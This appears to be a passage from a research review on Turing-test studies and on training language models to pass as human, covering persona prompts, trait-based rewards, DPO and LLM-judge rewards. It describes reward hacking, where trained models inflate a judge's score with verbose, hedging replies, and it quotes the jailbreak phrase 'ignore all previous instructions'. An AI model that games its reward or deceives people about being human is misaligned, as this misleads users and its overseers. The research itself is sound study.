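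GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026, which could do better or worse. GPT-5 scored below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached with Prolific workers, although the longer games may explain some of the difference. Binz and colleagues also found that, in one family of models, newer assistants differed more from their base models in how well they predicted people's responses. A more capable model could be better at playing a character but also have more habits that give it away.

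### What the judges asked

Most judges made small talk. They asked about their partner's day, job or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. In 19% of games, the judge asked whether the partner was human.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"), but few judges tried either. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that language models learn from a great deal of writing about falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so answers about such experiences may be easy to imitate. However, the study didn't assign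 strategies at random, so the judges who typed nonsense may have been better judges anyway.

The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers did, but this doesn't fully explain why they were harder to fool, because they were more accurate with every strategy except one. Jones and Bergen suggest that sharing a campus with the human players helped, since a judge could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch.

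When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some cited only a feeling. Judges tended to be right when they objected to how a partner handled questions, such as always asking one back, a habit that Li's handwritten rewards had encouraged. They also tended to be right when they picked a partner as the human for not knowing something. In 1991, some Loebner judges wrongly took Cynthia Clay for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. The same reasoning works fairly well against modern language models, which can say something about nearly any subject.

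Jones and Bergen asked judges about their age, their knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots, among other things, but none of the answers consistently predicted accuracy. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test of GPT-4, knowledge and practice had helped. The difference may come from the format or the models, but researchers can't count on finding good judges by recruiting people who know about AI.

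### What the persona changes

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. A win rate therefore reflects both the model and its instructions. The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* quotes Bergen as saying that models can appear humanlike but are perhaps less able to work out what that would take. The researchers did part of that work for the models by trying several prompts and keeping the best.

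Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result. Every program needs instructions of some kind, and a person wrote ELIZA's too. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt. The comparison between models supports their view. GPT-4.5 reached 73% and LLaMa only 56% with the same persona prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain the difference between them.

A harder objection is that the persona may work through superficial tricks of vocabulary and grammar. Jones and Bergen answer that a machine can fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed by tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. This is convincing for sense and relevance, because a partner who talks nonsense in slang would lose. But when both partners answer sensibly, as a person and GPT-4.5 usually will, something small may decide the judge's choice. Judges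 gave style as their reason most often, and it is much of what the persona prompt changed.

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can beat real people at seeming human because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a particular person does. They add that some people would presumably also win more than half their games against other people. GPT-4.5 may therefore have closely resembled one unusually convincing person, but its 73% win rate shows that it didn't resemble the participants as a group.

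The persona illustrates this difference. Suppose the machine always comes across as a slangy, introverted 19-year-old, and one in ten of the human players does too. A judge who knows this can pick as the human whichever partner doesn't sound like that. The judge will be right in the 90% of games where only the machine fits the description, and will have to guess in the 10% where both partners do. Half of those guesses will be right, so the judge's accuracy is 95%, however well the machine plays the part.

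The real judges had little chance to learn this. Each met the persona only twice, once with each model, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were correct. The Prolific participants were 39 years old on average, so for anyone who knew the prompt, a partner who seemed to be a teenager should have been a useful clue that it was a model. Yet the persona did better with them than with the undergraduates, whom it resembled more. They evidently judged whether the partner sounded like a person, without considering whether such a person was likely to be in the study.

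If these verdicts were the reward, training could teach a model to play just one such character. A researcher could prevent that by having the machine imitate a different, randomly chosen participant in each game. This would test whether a model can talk like people in general, as a simulated user must. Jones and Bergen raise a related possibility, that the human players would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like introverted 19-year-olds.

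### Reading a conversation and asking the questions

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, is the largest recent study, and it relied mainly on judges who read conversations they had not taken part in. It included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, across six tasks that included captioning images and predicting where people look in a picture. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, but many of its models are years older, including Blenderbot and GPT-3.5.

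For the conversation task, the researchers collected 510 exchanges of up to 24 messages between two people, two chatbots, or a person and a chatbot. Judges recognised human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, so their average accuracy was about 57%. Telling them that half the speakers were human made no significant difference. Neither did a practice round in which they learned after each answer whether it was correct.

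Judges were more accurate when a conversation included both a person and a machine. In these conversations they recognised the person 68% of the time and the machine 56%, an average of 62%. When both speakers were of the same kind, judges correctly labelled 64% of the human conversations but only 43% of the machine ones, an average of 53.5%. Blenderbot passed as human 67% of the time when talking to another chatbot and 49% when talking to a person. The chatbot was apparently easier to recognise when judges could compare it with a real person, as Turing's two-partner design assumes.

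The researchers were surprised that old chatbots did so well, so they also ran a live test. A judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app for 1 to 20 exchanges, then said which was which. The judges were right every time, even when the human players tried to sound like machines.

The judges now chose the topics and were looking for the machine. GPT-3.5 also sometimes declined a question by saying that it was an AI program, despite the made-up personal profile the researchers had given it, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. When the researchers repeated the test using Meta's Llama-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, 28 judges did not always identify the model in conversations of up to eight exchanges, though their accuracy rose as the conversations got longer. The perfect score against GPT-3.5 was therefore partly due to OpenAI's rules about what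 a chatbot may say, which a judge can detect without noticing anything about how it converses.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) compares readers and questioners more cleanly, because both judged the same conversations. People, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all judged transcripts of Turing tests less accurately than the interrogators who had conducted the tests, and the readers' overall accuracy was below chance. This fits Schnell's case for letting the judge ask the questions. It also means that a reward based on judging finished transcripts would lose some of what makes the live test demanding.

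### What a classifier noticed

Zhang and colleagues also gave the conversation task to machine judges, the main one being a simple classifier. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the classifier learned a boundary between the lists from human sentences and those from machine sentences. It judged one sentence at a time, while the human judges had the whole conversation.

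| Judge | Recognised people | Recognised machines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading a conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Classifier reading one sentence | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| ChatGPT, shown one labelled example | 59% | 56% | 58% |

The classifier was about as good as people at recognising people and much better at recognising machines. Blenderbot fooled human judges most often, but it was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect. A chatbot trained to fool one kind of judge could therefore still be easy for the other to detect.

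Most of the classifier's advantage seems to have come from seeing many labelled examples. When the researchers trained it on only as many examples as people had seen in their practice round, it did about as well as people did. It did slightly worse than people on conversations from chatbots left out of its training, although people still had the advantage of reading more than one sentence. ChatGPT performed poorly with no examples, but one labelled conversation brought it up to the human level.

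Human judges seem to benefit less from experience of this kind. The team's 33 AI experts recognised machine-written text more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human text. Jones and Bergen's judges who knew about language models didn't show even this modest advantage.

### Seven language models as interrogators

*When machines judge humanness* describes an experiment by researchers at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models each questioned hidden partners and then decided whether those partners were human. The models included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They represent the state of AI in roughly spring and summer 2025, according to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026).

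The hidden partners were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Each interrogator could ask up to ten questions and knew that the partner might lie. Each interrogator questioned every model twice, once when the model had a short instruction to act human and once when it had a detailed character to play. According to the Russian business site Инк, the character was a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and sometimes makes typos. Claude at first refused to pose as a human but agreed after the researchers explained that it was for a study.

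The interrogators caught a machine in only 3 of 98 tests. All three were among the 49 with the short instruction, and according to Инк, the interrogators recognized the machines by answers that were too neat and structured. The detailed character removed this clue and shortened the average answer to 39 words, compared with 38 for people. The interrogators caught no machines with the detailed character, but they caught so few without it that the difference doesn't show that the character helped.

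The models acting as interrogators called nearly every partner human. They correctly identified the volunteers in 123 of 140 tests, but the machines in only 3 of 98. Turing feared the opposite bias in his jury, and a test with a single partner allows both. Overall, the interrogators were right in 126 of 238 tests, or 53%, while answering "human" every time would have given 59%.

Their bias doesn't explain everything. The interrogators also estimated how likely each partner was to be human, averaging 0.88 for machines and 0.78 for people. If they had been forced to choose between a machine and a person, as Jones and Bergen's judges were, they would probably have picked the machine as the human more often than not. A program rewarded with these estimates would have started with a higher score than the people it was meant to imitate, so the reward would have done little to make it more like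 them.

Language models can learn to recognise machine text. Gemini did so almost perfectly in Meshi and colleagues' study after training on labelled conversations, and ChatGPT improved in Zhang's study after seeing a single example. Without such examples, the Paris interrogators had to rely on their existing idea of a human. They also concentrated on questions that are poor at exposing a language model. Their most common subjects were emotions (14% of questions) and memory (13%), and they most often justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality (26%) or emotions (25%) seemed. Claude asked more about reasoning and Mistral's model about hobbies, but neither approach worked. Most human judges made similar choices, favouring small talk and questions about feelings, and Jones and Bergen had found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies.

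## Traits extracted from Turing-test transcripts

Language models make poor Turing-test judges without examples to learn from, but their reasons can still be useful to someone who knows which partner was human. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) had GPT-5 read Jones and Bergen's transcripts and say which partner seemed human and why. They condensed its reasons into a list of traits and used the partners' true identities to weight each trait. The result resembles a hand-written reward, except that the traits and their weights come from data.

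### From 557 games to sixteen traits

Hasan and colleagues started with 1,116 games and dropped those in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557. For each game, GPT-5 read both conversations in random order, chose the human partner and gave three to five short statements about what made that partner seem human. This produced 2,735 statements, many nearly identical. A program grouped similar statements into 53 clusters, and a language model condensed these into 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."

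GPT-5 then read each conversation on its own and rated how well every trait described the hidden partner, from 1 (mostly absent) to 5 (conclusively present). To combine the ratings, the researchers used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate two groups, here people and machines. They kept the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative. The score is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ − 2.662

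where each a is a rating and each w is the weight of that trait. The score estimates the log-odds that the partner is human, so 0 means an even chance and 2 means a probability of about 88%.

| Judge | Conversations seen at once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People in the live games | Two | 54.6% |
| GPT-5, choosing the human | Two | 64.8% |
| 32 traits, rated by GPT-5 | One | 77.5% |
| 16 traits, rated by GPT-5 | One | 77.1% |

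Guessing would give 50% in every row. The trait score did best even though it was based on one conversation at a time, which makes the task harder than comparing two. If the scores of people and machines follow bell curves of equal width, choosing the higher score from a pair of one person and one machine would identify the human about 85% of the time.

The gain probably comes from learning whether each trait suggests a human or a machine. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, chose the human in only 40% of games, so it usually picked the machine. A regression fitted to the same model's ratings of the 32 traits reached 74% accuracy. The model could evidently detect differences between people and machines but misread which one they indicated. The regression corrected this because it was trained on games with the correct answers, which neither the human judges nor the prompted models had.

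### What one point is worth

Each additional point scored for brief, casual replies roughly quadruples the estimated odds that the partner is human. An additional point for small typos and informal grammar doubles them, while one for "natural, idiomatic phrasing" halves them.

Suppose a judge asks two partners what they did at the weekend. One types "nothing much, slept adn watched tvv". The other writes, "I had a pretty low-key weekend! I caught up on some sleep and finally binged that show everyone's been raving about." The ratings below are invented, but the weights are published values rounded to two decimals.

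| Trait | Weight | Short reply: rating | Contribution | Long reply: rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and casual, without over-explaining | 1.37 | 5 | 6.87 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation, informal grammar | 0.71 | 4 | 2.83 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | 3 | −2.18 | 5 | −3.63 |
| Total for these traits | | | 7.52 | | −0.18 |

If the replies were rated equally on the other thirteen traits, the short one would score 7.7 points higher, and more than half of that gap would come from brevity. The real score applies to whole conversations, which would rarely differ this much.

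### Why natural phrasing counts against a speaker

GPT-5 proposed all sixteen traits as signs of a human, but about half have negative weights, including slang, playful humour, emojis, niche cultural references and follow-up questions.

This is partly because GPT-5 chose the wrong partner in 35% of games. At five statements per game, the 361 games it got right could have supplied at most 1,805 of the 2,735 statements. At least 930 must therefore come from games in which GPT-5 mistook the machine for the human, so they describe what made a machine convincing.

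The bots' instructions also affect the weights. The persona prompt printed in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* instructed models to use slang such as "fr" and "ngl", to be a bit humorous, and to ask some questions back. Slang, humour and follow-up questions all have negative weights. The prompt also called for replies of fewer than five words most of the time, but brevity still counts strongly towards being human, perhaps because the models without a persona explained too much.

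The traits overlap, and each weight describes the effect of changing one rating while the other fifteen stay the same. The weight on idiomatic phrasing therefore means that when two partners were equally brief, careless and so on, the one with the smoother phrasing was more likely to be a machine. It doesn't mean that people in general phrase things unnaturally. This is plausible, since language models are very good at fluent phrasing. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the negative weights make the traits harder to interpret, and suggest that future versions could restrict them.

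### These people against these bots

The score measures how one group of students and paid online participants differed from a few prompted models in a five-minute chat game. It estimates the ideal judge's log(p_human / p_machine) for those particular machines. If Jones and Bergen had told their bots to avoid slang, slang might have received a positive weight, even with the people talking as before. Hasan's team also dropped short conversations, which removed many of the tersest partners from a dataset in which brevity mattered most.

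The team also tested the score on conversations from *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), in which clinicians and students practised discussing serious illness with either trained actors or an AI patient called SOPHIE. The 73 conversations with actors scored −1.66 on average, and the 73 with the AI patient scored −4.68. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen conversation with an actor outscores a randomly chosen one with the AI patient, was 0.907.

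The score therefore measured something that wasn't specific to the chat game, but the AI patient was easy to tell apart from the actors. It ran on GPT-3.5, and users in Haut's study complained of robotic phrases such as "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions". Its turns also averaged 25 words, compared with 20 for the actors, which would count against it on the trait with the largest weight.

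The ranking also transferred better than the scale did. The average actor scored −1.66, which corresponds to a 16% probability of being human and would fail a 50% cutoff. Hasan and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences between the settings, such as the rarity of emojis in medical conversations. But emojis have a negative weight, so leaving them out raises the score. A more likely cause is that transcribed speech lacks typos and lowercase texting.

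### Training on ranked pairs

To turn the score into training data, the team invented 1,800 patients, each with a biography, a medical condition and a reason for seeing a doctor. Eight language models wrote both sides of these patients' conversations with a doctor, and GPT-5 rated the patient's side of each. The researchers then paired conversations about the same patient, keeping pairs whose scores differed by at least half a standard deviation. This gave 7,175 pairs, each with a "chosen" conversation and a lower-scoring "rejected" one.

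The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO requires no separate reward model, and the model being trained doesn't have to generate new text along the way. For a chosen conversation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

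Here π is the probability from the model being trained, π₀ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β, which Hasan's team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen conversation by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin influence further updates less.

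DPO has the same goal as ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Yuan and colleagues worked out when this kind of training would reproduce human behaviour exactly. The reward r must satisfy

r(y) = β log(p_human(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

HAL's score is a lot like this formula, because it also estimates the logarithm of the ratio of a human probability to a machine probability. But HAL's machine probability comes from Jones and Bergen's bots, whereas the formula needs the probability from the model about to be trained. HAL's pairs also record only which conversation scored higher, not by how much. If the briefer conversation in a pair scored higher, training pushes the model towards it even when the model is already as brief as a person.

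Yuan and colleagues also compared ways of making a model's answers to online questions more human. Using DPO to favour human answers over the model's own brought limited and inconsistent gains. Training the model to predict the human answers, all weighted equally, made its answers much harder for a classifier to tell from human ones and brought their length and variety closer to human levels. Hasan's team skipped this kind of imitation stage because their models could already follow the dialogue format, but the stage would also have given the models human examples to copy.

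### Which patient seems more human?

The team trained seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their scores generally rose over ten passes through the data, with no clear relationship between a model's size and its gain. Most of the average scores stayed below zero, but so did the human actors' average.

For the human evaluation, 69 people recruited online played a doctor and chatted with two simulated patients side by side. Both patients had the same persona, which hadn't been used to train the model. After at least two turns with each, participants said which seemed more human. An answer of "certainly" counted as a full win, "likely" as three-quarters of a win, and a tie as half a win.

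| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training | 227 | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 207 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% |

These win rates are averages over two opponents, and Hasan and colleagues don't report how the trained model did against the untrained version. The counts imply 108 such comparisons. The win rates are consistent with an exact tie between the two versions, if the trained model won 72% of its comparisons with GPT-4o-mini and the untrained one won 58% of its own comparisons with GPT-4o-mini. The team's chess-style ratings imply that the trained model would beat the untrained one about 55% of the time, but with 108 comparisons, a result of that size could easily be chance. The team's public repository, ROC-HCI's *HAL*, includes the survey results, so other researchers can check the direct comparison.

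No human patient took part either, so the result shows that people found the trained model more human than GPT-4o-mini, but not that it could pass for a person. When asked how they had decided, 22 of the 55 participants mentioned brevity and 18 mentioned familiar signs of AI text, such as long dashes. The researchers note that these criteria resemble HAL's traits, which suggests that the score captures much of what people look for in a text chat.

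The advantage disappeared when the patients could speak. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026), 59 clinicians and students talked to both models through a video avatar. Of these, 54% found GPT-4o-mini more natural and human-like, 22% found HAL more so, and the rest noticed no difference. Voice, delays and turn-taking may all have affected this judgement. Speech also can't convey lowercase letters or typing errors, which the score rewards. The participants' own communication scores were almost identical with the two models, at 0.437 and 0.438.

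Hasan, Zhao and Hoque also used two tests of emotional intelligence to check whether the training had damaged other abilities. On one test, EQBench3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 40.8 to 49.0, while the score of the Qwen model used in the human evaluation fell from 54.7 to 52.3. Larger models' scores changed little. The paper's abstract describes the models' "overall performance" as unaffected, which is a broader claim than this evidence supports. Its limitations section acknowledges that the tests didn't cover every ability or behaviour relevant to safety.

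### Does an interpretable reward make hacking easier to see?

Hasan and colleagues argue that a score made of readable traits is a "practical safeguard against reward hacking". To illustrate this, they compared the Qwen model's trait ratings before and after training. Brevity changed most, as expected given its large weight. Ratings also became less varied for brevity, asking follow-up questions, staying on topic and giving direct answers about oneself, but more varied for slang and references to recent activity.

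A single opaque score would have risen without revealing any of this. The weights also show a problem before training starts, because three of those four traits count against being human. A simulated patient therefore earns a higher score by asking fewer follow-up questions, wandering off topic and answering less directly. Some real patients behave like that, but a narrower range of simulated patients is a loss even if each one seems human. The reference model in DPO is supposed to help preserve variety, but it didn't prevent this narrowing.

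Shorter replies might make the model more like a patient, or they might be reward hacking that exploits the largest weight. The judge's ratings can't show which, because the same judge chose the training pairs. *Human or Machine?*, a study of spoken conversation, instead had crowdworkers rate Turing-test dialogues on 18 traits. Crowdworker ratings would be a useful independent check, but collecting them for thousands of training conversations would be expensive.

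Ratings on the sixteen traits also can't reveal a problem that none of the traits describes. For example, if every simulated patient told the same story about a difficult daughter, each conversation could still get excellent ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics had a similar limitation.

Still, some evidence suggests that splitting up a judgement helps. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) reports that preference models built from separate features were more robust when researchers trained against them. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) tracks ten aspects of human-like chat separately and gives more weight to those on which the model is weak. A model trained that way would gain less from further brevity as it became briefer, whereas HAL's weight on brevity stays at 1.37 throughout.

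A different approach is to look for new faults during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically reads the outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone kept raising the score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the results improved. The same procedure could be added to HAL, where it might catch the story about the daughter even if no one had listed it in advance.

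## Language models as judges that supply the reward

Hasan's team used a language model's ratings to choose training examples in advance. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare replies, can also supply the reward while another model trains. It needs written instructions rather than the thousands of labelled examples the 2017 discriminator needed. But the interrogators in Paris recognised only 3 machines in 98 tests, and a model could satisfy a judge like that without becoming more human-like. That would be reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without improving the property it stands for.

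Two studies from 2026 used LLM judges to train models to say what a person would say next, and reached opposite conclusions. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) found that rewards from a judge made the model's replies worse, while rewarding the log-probability of real replies improved them. Wang and colleagues found that training with a judge that ran a miniature Turing test produced better user simulators than training with log-probability.

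### A judge that scores similarity

Gandhi's team used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short conversations that people wrote about everyday subjects. They split the training conversations at every turn, which gave 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next turn. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model wrote 16 candidate replies for each example, and training with GRPO made the higher-scoring replies more likely. In half of the experiments, the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

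The judge gave each candidate up to one point for having the same meaning as the real reply, and up to one more for including all of its information. The researchers also considered scoring style and intention, but dropped both because even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, agreed only weakly with human ratings on them (correlations of 0.35 and 0.34). Its correlations on meaning and completeness were above 0.5. The reward therefore left out style, the reason human judges gave most often for their verdicts in Jones and Bergen's live tests. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so the judge was another copy of the 3-billion-parameter model.

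Two annotators then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations and chose the more natural and appropriate reply, with ties allowed.

| Training | Final reward from the judge (maximum 2) | Average log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
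| Maximum likelihood | | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability reward, with reasoning | | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, yet the models trained on them won no comparisons. They wrote long, accommodating replies full of unnecessary reassurance. They also repeated recent lines, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in parentheses. These behaviors make sense given the two criteria, since neither penalizes saying too much, and a reply that covers several possibilities is more likely to include the real one.

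The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, but the model found new tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

The log-probability figure of −10.2 probably exaggerates the damage, because a model that always gave one excellent reply would assign almost no probability to any other, including the one the person gave. Reasoning makes this worse, because a model rarely gives a different reply once its reasoning has settled on one. The human comparisons don't have this problem, and they show a clear failure, with no wins in 200 judgements.

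### Log-probability as the reward

A model can raise the log-probability of real replies only by predicting them better. In the earlier example, people gave replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the average log-probability that different models would assign to people's replies.

| Machine's probabilities for A, B and C | Average log-probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (a perfect mimic) | −1.03 |
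| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −1.55 |
| 1, 0, 0 | minus infinity |

No other probabilities can beat those of the perfect mimic. A fixed discriminator gave its highest reward to the machine in the last row.

Log-probability mainly penalises a machine for leaving out things that people say, whereas a judge mainly penalises it for saying things that people wouldn't. Suppose a machine talks exactly like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half. Any judge would spot the gibberish at once. But the machine still gives each real human reply half the probability that a perfect mimic would, which lowers the reply's log-probability by only 0.69, or 0.07 per word in a ten-word reply.

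Maximum-likelihood training already uses this reward, but reasoning complicates it. The probability of the real reply y in conversation x now depends on the reasoning z that the model writes first:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so nobody can calculate it. Gandhi's team treated the reasoning as a latent variable, meaning one that affects the data but doesn't appear in it. They maximised a quantity that they could estimate from samples:

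E_z[log p(y | x, z)] ≤ log p(y | x)

The left side is the log-probability of the real reply, averaged over the reasoning the model tends to write. It can't exceed the right side, because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two lines of reasoning, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Its overall probability is 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.39, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.61. Raising the left side therefore raises the minimum possible value of the right side, which is the quantity the researchers care about.

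For each sampled piece of reasoning, the weights move in the direction

∇ log p(y | x, z) + (log p(y | x, z) − b) ∇ log p(z | x)

The first term is maximum likelihood, which makes the real reply more probable after the reasoning the model wrote. The second is REINFORCE applied to the reasoning, with the log-probability of the real reply as the reward and the group's average reward as the baseline b. In the example, the first line of reasoning scores 0.69 above the baseline of −1.61 and becomes more likely, while the second scores 0.69 below it and becomes less likely.

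One printed sample shows what reasoning may add. In the real conversation, a mother offers to take a sick child to the doctor. The model trained by plain maximum likelihood wrote that the child should go to the doctor, while the model trained with reasoning wrote that it would call the doctor and stay home with the child.

The evidence that reasoning helps overall is weaker. Reasoning improved the average log-probability from −1.72 to −1.24, but the win rates, 49.75% against 47.25%, differ by five judgements out of 200, which could easily be chance. The study is strong evidence against the judge that Gandhi's team used, and good evidence for training on real replies, with or without reasoning.

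### A judge that looks for the real user

Wang and colleagues wanted to imitate particular people, so they gave their model several of a user's earlier conversations along with the current one. They used chats between people and AI assistants from PRISM, and discussions from Reddit. Their method, Turing-RL, started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They first trained the model to imitate real replies, each paired with reasoning that the model had written beforehand to explain it. They then used reinforcement learning on different users, with four candidate replies per example.

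The judge was Qwen3.5-397B, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the model in training. It received the user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two replies in random order, one from the user and one from the model. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 on three questions: whether it responded to something sensible, whether the user would plausibly want to say it, and whether its style and length fitted the user. It subtracted penalties for faults such as copying earlier text or sounding like an assistant. The difference between the two totals determined a score s from 1 (the user's reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the model's reply definitely is), with 4 meaning the judge could not distinguish them.

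In one training example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The user's real reply was "is it safe to drink the rain", while the model wrote "What is the water cycle?" According to the judge, the model's question was perfectly logical, but the user normally typed in lowercase and often left out question marks. The real reply got 2.8 points and the model's got 2.0, which made s equal to 3. Typing style decided this case, and a judge that scored only similarity of meaning would have missed it.

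The judge's instructions run to several pages, and some are very specific. One rule penalizes attacking a claim that nobody made, typically with a phrase like "the real issue is". Rules like this probably describe tricks that the model had tried, so the judge still depends partly on a handwritten list.

### The cap on the reward

The score becomes a reward through the formula

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

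A score of 1 gives a reward of 0, a score of 4 gives 0.5, and a score of 5 gives 0.67. The formula counts scores of 6 and 7 as 5, so they also give 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped scores at 5 because they thought a reply that seems much more human than a real person's is a likely sign of reward hacking, which they had seen in preliminary runs.

The cap only partly solves the problem that a perfect mimic should win just half the time. Real people sometimes write messages that are out of character, so the judge would score even a perfect mimic sometimes above 4 and sometimes below it. If its scores were 2 and 6 equally often, its average reward would be 0.42. A model that always wrote the user's most typical kind of message, and scored 5 every time, would average 0.67. The cap limits how much a model can gain by being too typical, but a slightly too typical model still gets a higher reward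 than a perfect mimic.

Wang's team also penalised replies whose length differed too much from that of the real reply. In chat, there was no penalty for replies between 0.6 and 1.4 times the length of the real one. A reply twice as long lost about 0.09, and the maximum penalty was 0.40. On Reddit, the permitted range was 0.8 to 1.1. This penalty would have discouraged the long replies that Gandhi's judge rewarded.

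### What people chose

Wang's team tested the simulators on 360 participants, who read a user's earlier messages and chose which of two replies that user had written. Each figure in the table is the share of 600 judgements in which participants chose the model's reply. The similarity version had the same starting point, but its judge scored how well each reply matched the content of the real one.

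| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the Turing reward raised the model from 41% to the ideal 50%, but the similarity reward did equally well. On chat, the Turing reward beat both alternatives, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.022. These were two of four comparisons between versions that appear to have been planned. After a standard correction for four comparisons, only the improvement over imitation on Reddit remains significant.

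The model appears to have overshot on chat despite the cap. People chose it over the real user 57% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 62%, while a perfect mimic would be chosen 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the simulators using the same criteria as the training judge, gave versions of the chat simulator an average score of about 4.3, also above the score for being unable to tell the model from the real user. Imitation alone had already scored 49% with people.

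That doesn't show that the imitation-only model is better. Claude identified the real user more reliably against that model than against the one trained with the Turing reward, so the participants may have missed real differences. In most conditions, Claude was at least as accurate as the majority vote of about six people. It did far better than the Paris interrogators had, presumably because it could compare two replies and had samples of the user's writing. Wang and colleagues treat the human results as a check on broad trends, especially on Reddit, where participants spent 43% longer on each question.

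### Why the two studies disagree

Neither team tested the other's best method. Gandhi's team did not have its judge pick the human reply out of two. Wang's team tested the log-probability reward without the first term of Gandhi's gradient, because training was more stable that way. Their version rewarded reasoning that made the real reply likely, but it did not directly train the model to write such a reply. They left this version out of the human test because Claude had rated it below the others. Their finding that the Turing reward beats log-probability therefore depends on an incomplete version of the method and on an LLM judge's ratings.

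Matching the real reply can't be what reduced Gandhi's models to zero, because Wang and colleagues also rewarded a model for matching it, and people chose that model's replies about half the time. This result counts against the obvious explanation for the rest of the disagreement, which is that the goal should be picking out the human rather than matching a single reply. Wang and colleagues favour that explanation even though their own result counts against it, and it fits the old objection to BLEU that two good replies can say completely different things.

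The cap can't explain the difference either, because the similarity reward had no such cap and didn't collapse. Several other differences remain:

- **The judge's ability.** Gandhi's judge was no more capable than the model it was judging, whereas Wang's was much larger. The tricks that fooled the small judge worked less well on Claude.
- **The judge's instructions.** Wang's similarity judge deducted points for unsupported extra content. It gave zero to replies that copied the conversation or answered like an assistant. Gandhi's judge had no criterion for any of this, although the researchers filtered some replies separately.
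- **The starting point.** Gandhi's team applied the judge's reward to a model that still wrote like an assistant, while Wang's had already learned to imitate users. The second model had less to unlearn and more human replies to choose among.
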